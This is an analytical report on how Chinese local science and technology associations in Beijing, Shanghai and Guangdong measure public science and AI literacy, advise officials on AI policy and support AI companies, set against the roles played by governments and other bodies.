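*我国公民科学素质的发展现状与特征* (Gao Hongbin, Ren Lei, Hu Junping and colleagues, 2025) explains the method of the previous survey, which CAST ran with the National Bureau of Statistics in 2024. The survey collected 30,000 responses, 10,000 through home interviews and 20,000 online through a link sent by text message, with quotas to match the make-up of the population. The questions cover scientific thinking, knowledge, methods and problem-solving. A score of 70 out of 100 counts as scientific literacy, and a score of 55 counts as basic literacy.

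The 2024 sample included 1,200 people each in Beijing and Shanghai and 900 in Guangdong. Even if samples this size were random, each local figure would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way. If the 2025 samples were similar, a city's rise of a point or two in one year could easily be due to chance.

Some officials nevertheless use the survey to judge popularization work. Long Aimin, who heads that work at the Zhejiang association, compared the survey to a medical check-up that shows how well the work is going. But schooling strongly affects the results. In 2024, 46.20% of people with at least a bachelor's degree were scientifically literate, against 3.11% of those with primary schooling or less. Beijing and Shanghai have many graduates, so they would probably score well whatever their associations did.

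The survey has asked about AI since 2024, mainly about use and attitudes. In that year, 20.7% of people said they used AI always or often, 64.2% said they could use it skillfully in everyday work, and 41.5% thought it would replace their current or hoped-for job. These results do not show whether people can recognize a false answer from a chatbot. Gao and colleagues want popularization to increase public understanding, acceptance and support of AI. Those aims can conflict, since someone who understands AI's faults may support it less.

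In 2025, 73.2% of people favored more AI in daily life and 82.3% were confident in China's AI development. 人民網日本語版 presents these figures as growing acceptance, but the closest figures for 2024 were slightly higher, at 75.5% and 83.2%. The wording of the questions may have changed between the two years.

The first national figures on AI literacy itself came from the internet regulator. In November 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China reported that 47.46% of adults had at least basic AI literacy and 4.75% were at an advanced level. Its announcement does not explain whether people answered test questions or rated themselves, and it gives no AI figures for individual provinces. The survey was online, so it probably missed many of the older people who most need an introductory class.

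## What do they advise governments, and how do they help local AI companies?

Local associations advise officials on AI mostly through internal papers, so outsiders can rarely tell whether the advice changed anything. Their help for companies is easier to see, but in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, government departments make the main AI policies and run the larger events that connect companies with customers.

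### How advice reaches officials

An association may commission a study from a university team or a learned society, or collect proposals from its members. Its staff condense the material into a short internal paper and send it to the local Party committee and government. A leader who finds the paper useful can write a comment on it and pass it to a department. The political scientist Wang Shaoguang calls this kind of route "inside access", because advisers try to persuade decision-makers without first winning over the public.

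Suppose engineers at several Shanghai hospitals told the association that they didn't know where to get an ethics review for a diagnostic AI system. The association could write a two-page paper recommending a shared service center, and the city could set one up without outsiders learning where the idea came from.

The other main route for advice is the local political consultative conference, an advisory body in which the associations have members. They can submit a proposal, which the conference refers to a government department for a reply. This leaves more of a record than an internal paper, but the department can welcome the proposal without acting on it.

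It is harder to establish what the Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong associations have recommended on AI than what they have hosted. A title or published summary shows only what an association studied, and a leader's comment shows only that someone senior read the paper. Showing that an association influenced a policy would require the paper itself, the date officials received it, and some sign that they changed their plans as a result.

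In 2026, the Guangdong Party committee's commission for science and technology, a Party body separate from the provincial science department, issued a plan for AI in scientific research. Nanfang Daily's *广东印发AI赋能科研省级专项方案* (2026) describes 19 tasks in seven fields, including medicine, materials and the social sciences. By 2027 the province aims to have at least five AI models for particular fields and 30 demonstration projects in research. A task force will coordinate the departments involved. The supporting measures include research on ethical risks and standards for assessing the models' accuracy.

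Nanfang Daily does not mention the Guangdong association. A scientists' association could well have recommended those last two measures, but so could a university, a national ministry or the commission's own staff. The national measures on AI ethics review, issued in March, may alone explain why the provincial plan reported in June covers ethics.

Public advice is easier to trace. On 24 July 2026 the Shanghai Party committee adopted a document on making the city a hub for AI development and governance. Two weeks later, in Fudan University's *After the Plenum* (2026), Fudan professor Gao Qiqi suggested how to carry it out. Gao proposed a task force on international AI governance and "sandboxes", districts where companies could try new products under adapted rules. Gao also wanted the city to publish AI governance indices that investors and government buyers could use.

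Anyone can check in a year or two whether Shanghai did these things, but that wouldn't show who persuaded the city. Gao is a research fellow at the Fudan-based center that released its own governance index in July, so officials could have learned of the idea from the index. The article does not mention the Shanghai association, although an association could have made the same suggestions in private.

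### What the associations offer companies

Local associations can introduce a company to researchers who understand its problem, and CAST has run a national matchmaking program since 2020. For longer collaborations, a senior scientist's team works with the company's engineers on an agreed task through an expert workstation. Associations also run talent programs that support early-career researchers. These services probably matter most to smaller AI companies, since large ones can hire their own specialists.

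Learned societies, industry associations and alliances can also help companies by publishing group standards, which companies adopt voluntarily. Shanghai's science and technology commission (上海市科学技术委员会) counts ten group standards for AI training data, along with three industry standards, among the city's results for 2025. AI companies can compare data more easily if sellers describe it in the same way. The associations' member societies can contribute expertise, but the city government sets the overall direction. It released guidelines for Shanghai's whole system of AI standards in July 2026, according to Fudan University.

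Guangdong's 2025 "Greater Bay Area Cup" is a small but clear example of an association backing an activity useful to AI companies. It was a contest in using AI for scientific research, open to students, researchers and people in industry from all over China. 广东省计算数学学会's *第三届“大湾区杯”AI for Science科技竞赛第一轮通知* (2025) names the Guangdong association as the guiding unit and the society, which represents computational mathematicians, as the host. Three teams could win gold awards of 10,000 yuan each before tax.

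Three universities assisted, along with Baidu's PaddlePaddle and the community around Huawei's MindSpore, both software for building AI models. The contest let the two companies show their tools to potential users and recruits. The society organized the contest, so the association's main contribution was probably its official backing.

The Guangdong association also keeps in touch with the societies. Feng Juan, the association official who was a guest at the Guangzhou forum on AI in research, attended the annual meeting of the province's high-performance computing society in November 2025, as did an official of the Guangzhou association. According to 广东省高性能计算学会 (2025), the society and Sun Yat-sen University hosted the meeting alongside an international conference on computing and robots, and about 200 people came. Several local technology companies sponsored it. Association officials can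 use such meetings to learn what companies need and introduce them to others, though the society's account includes no example of this.

### Who is behind the new AI bodies?

The Beijing Artificial Intelligence Association may have no formal connection to the Beijing association for science and technology, despite the similar name. It was inaugurated on 27 March 2026 at the Zhongguancun Forum, the city's large annual technology conference, together with an alliance for open-source AI. Beijing Municipal Government's *'AI Theme Day' Starts as Part of 2026 ZGC Forum Annual Conference* (2026) does not identify a supervising body for either group.

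Chinese social organizations register with a civil affairs department and often also have a supervising authority. For an AI body, the supervisor could be the local association, the science and technology commission or the economy bureau. Some industry and science bodies can register without one. The new body's name and launch location don't show which arrangement applies, so its supervisor is unconfirmed and its work should not count as the Beijing association's.

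It is also unclear who proposed an alliance for AI in research in Guangdong, because Science and Technology Daily does not name who called for it at the 2026 Greater Bay Area Science Forum. The provincial plan covers the same subject and includes a community for open-source developers, so the proposal may well have come from the bodies carrying out the plan. This is an inference from the subject and timing, and the Guangdong association could still have been involved.

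Earlier alliances in the province had various founders. For example, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) and Huawei launched one for the AI industry in Nansha in May 2025 (China Daily, 2025). The theme of the AI session at the science forum that December was governance, but the results featured in China Daily's *Greater Bay Area Science Forum highlights AI development* (2025) were a report on technology trends from a national institute and an industrial software model that Huawei launched with a regional innovation center.

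Guangdong also has "innovation consortia", in which companies and researchers work on shared technical problems. A leading company usually heads them. The AI consortium launched in Huizhou on 21 September 2026 has more than 30 members, including the car electronics maker Desay SV, research institutes and investors. The members plan to work on common industrial problems and test inventions before mass production. Learned societies can also lead consortia. Southern Metropolis Daily's *从AI赛道到电力装备领域，广东多地密集布局创新联合体* (2026) describes a consortium on eye health that the provincial optometry society and a Sun Yat-sen University department started in 2019, with AI companies among the members.

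A local association could realistically have more effect on industry by helping companies find partners, since it has member societies in many fields and branches in companies. A society that brings partners together can also influence what they test and which standards they use.

### What governments do themselves

On 22 September 2026 Guangdong's science department and Guangzhou's science bureau hosted a matchmaking meeting on AI for research. Almost 150 people came from government, universities, laboratories, companies and investment firms. Guangzhou Laboratory presented a set of cooperating AI agents for biologists, and an institute in Dongguan showed one that reads engineering drawings to help design metal-stamping dies.

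Experts at the meeting also discussed making unmanned vehicles and drones safe through backup systems, secure communications, testing and certification. This discussion was closer to practical AI safety than most of the associations' own events. Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI当“创新帮手”！* (2026) reports that companies and researchers then held talks, but gives no number of deals.

Beijing's economy bureau and the Chaoyang district government organized a similar forum on 3 July. Four organizations from Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing, signed up to try products from four Beijing suppliers. Other partners agreed to test AI in Chaoyang's water system and to put robot guides in a government service hall. China Science Daily's *2026全球数字经济大会人工智能融合应用发展论坛在京举办* (2026) lists an AI industry alliance and several other bodies that assisted, but not the Beijing association.

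The government has an advantage here because it controls things AI companies want. A district can let a company test its product in a public building, and a city can change the conditions under which companies use data. Beijing Youth Daily's *北京何以打造“人工智能第一城”* (2026) reports that Beijing has set up a regulatory sandbox for AI training data and a base where companies can train on data. An association can introduce a company to the official who makes these decisions, but it can't make them itself.

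Governments also choose which work to promote. In August 2026 Beijing's science and technology commission published 16 examples of AI in scientific research, in five groups: autonomous laboratories, valuable applications, models, data, and tools and services for researchers. One is a chemistry laboratory at Tsinghua University that automates every step from designing a molecule to analysing it. Another is an online platform, built by the company DP Technology and a Beijing institute, that helps scientists read papers, run calculations and do experiments.

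According to 新京报's *2026智能大会在京举行* (2026), the commission plans to keep collecting and publishing cases. Being listed could help a company win customers, and the list shows other laboratories what the city wants them to copy. An association could publish a list too, but applicants have more reason to take note of the commission's choices because it also administers research programs.

Other bodies outside government departments also offer services to AI companies. In June the trade promotion councils of Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei brought together 200 business parks, financial institutions and companies for one-to-one talks. Thirty-seven companies reached preliminary agreements, in AI and other industries. The Beijing chamber of commerce opened an AI committee the same day to help companies expand abroad, as 新京报's *京津冀联手发倡议、揭牌专委会* (2026) reports. In Shanghai, one AI business community in Pudong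 held 64 matchmaking events in 2025, according to 上海市科学技术委员会.

Companies can also get safety services elsewhere. The Beijing Municipal Government announced a new center for them in March 2026 (*Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated*, 2026). The associations therefore probably help industry most by giving it access to scientists across many disciplines, which a business park or chamber of commerce would find hard to match.

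### Do the associations speak for the Party or for scientists?

People commonly see bodies like these either as a way for the Party to pass policy down to members or as a way for members to tell the Party what they need. Jonathan Unger and Anita Chan, writing in 1995 about China's official mass organizations, noted that Leninist theory gave these "transmission belts" both tasks, but that under Mao, passing down instructions regularly crowded out representing members' interests.

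The AI cases include many examples of higher authorities passing their priorities down. One is Cai Qi's speech to CAST's congress in July. The Guangdong high-performance computing society (广东省高性能计算学会) published a pledge from its meeting to work under the leadership of the associations above it and to use high-performance computing to advance AI, robotics and medicine. The notice for the AI research contest also cites the central government's policy of spreading AI through the economy.

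But official language of this kind is routine in China and doesn't show that the Party planned the activity. Mathematicians and engineers have their own reasons to hold contests and conferences, and citing a national policy may make it easier to find sponsors and a venue.

Some cases fit the other view better. The Shanghai association used a salon in June to put scientists' legal worries before a judge. CAST's boycott of an AI conference in March defended Chinese researchers, but Chinese officials had their own reasons to object to the US sanctions list behind the dispute, so the boycott did not require CAST to disagree with the Party.

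A harder test would be a case in which scientists opposed a local AI policy and their association took their side. For example, researchers in Guangdong might think the targets for 2027 would reward hurried demonstrations over careful work. If the association argued for lower targets and the province agreed, that would be good evidence that the association carries scientists' views to the government. Neither the salon nor the boycott is such a case.

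The associations probably look more obedient in the public record than they are, because they announce their agreement with Party policy openly and have good reason to keep criticism in internal papers. Their lack of independence might even help them criticize, since officials may take an awkward warning about AI more seriously from a body they trust, and the association can give it without embarrassing them. But the Party committee that receives the warning also has a large influence on who leads the association, so the association's leaders have a strong incentive to raise problems that officials are already willing to solve.
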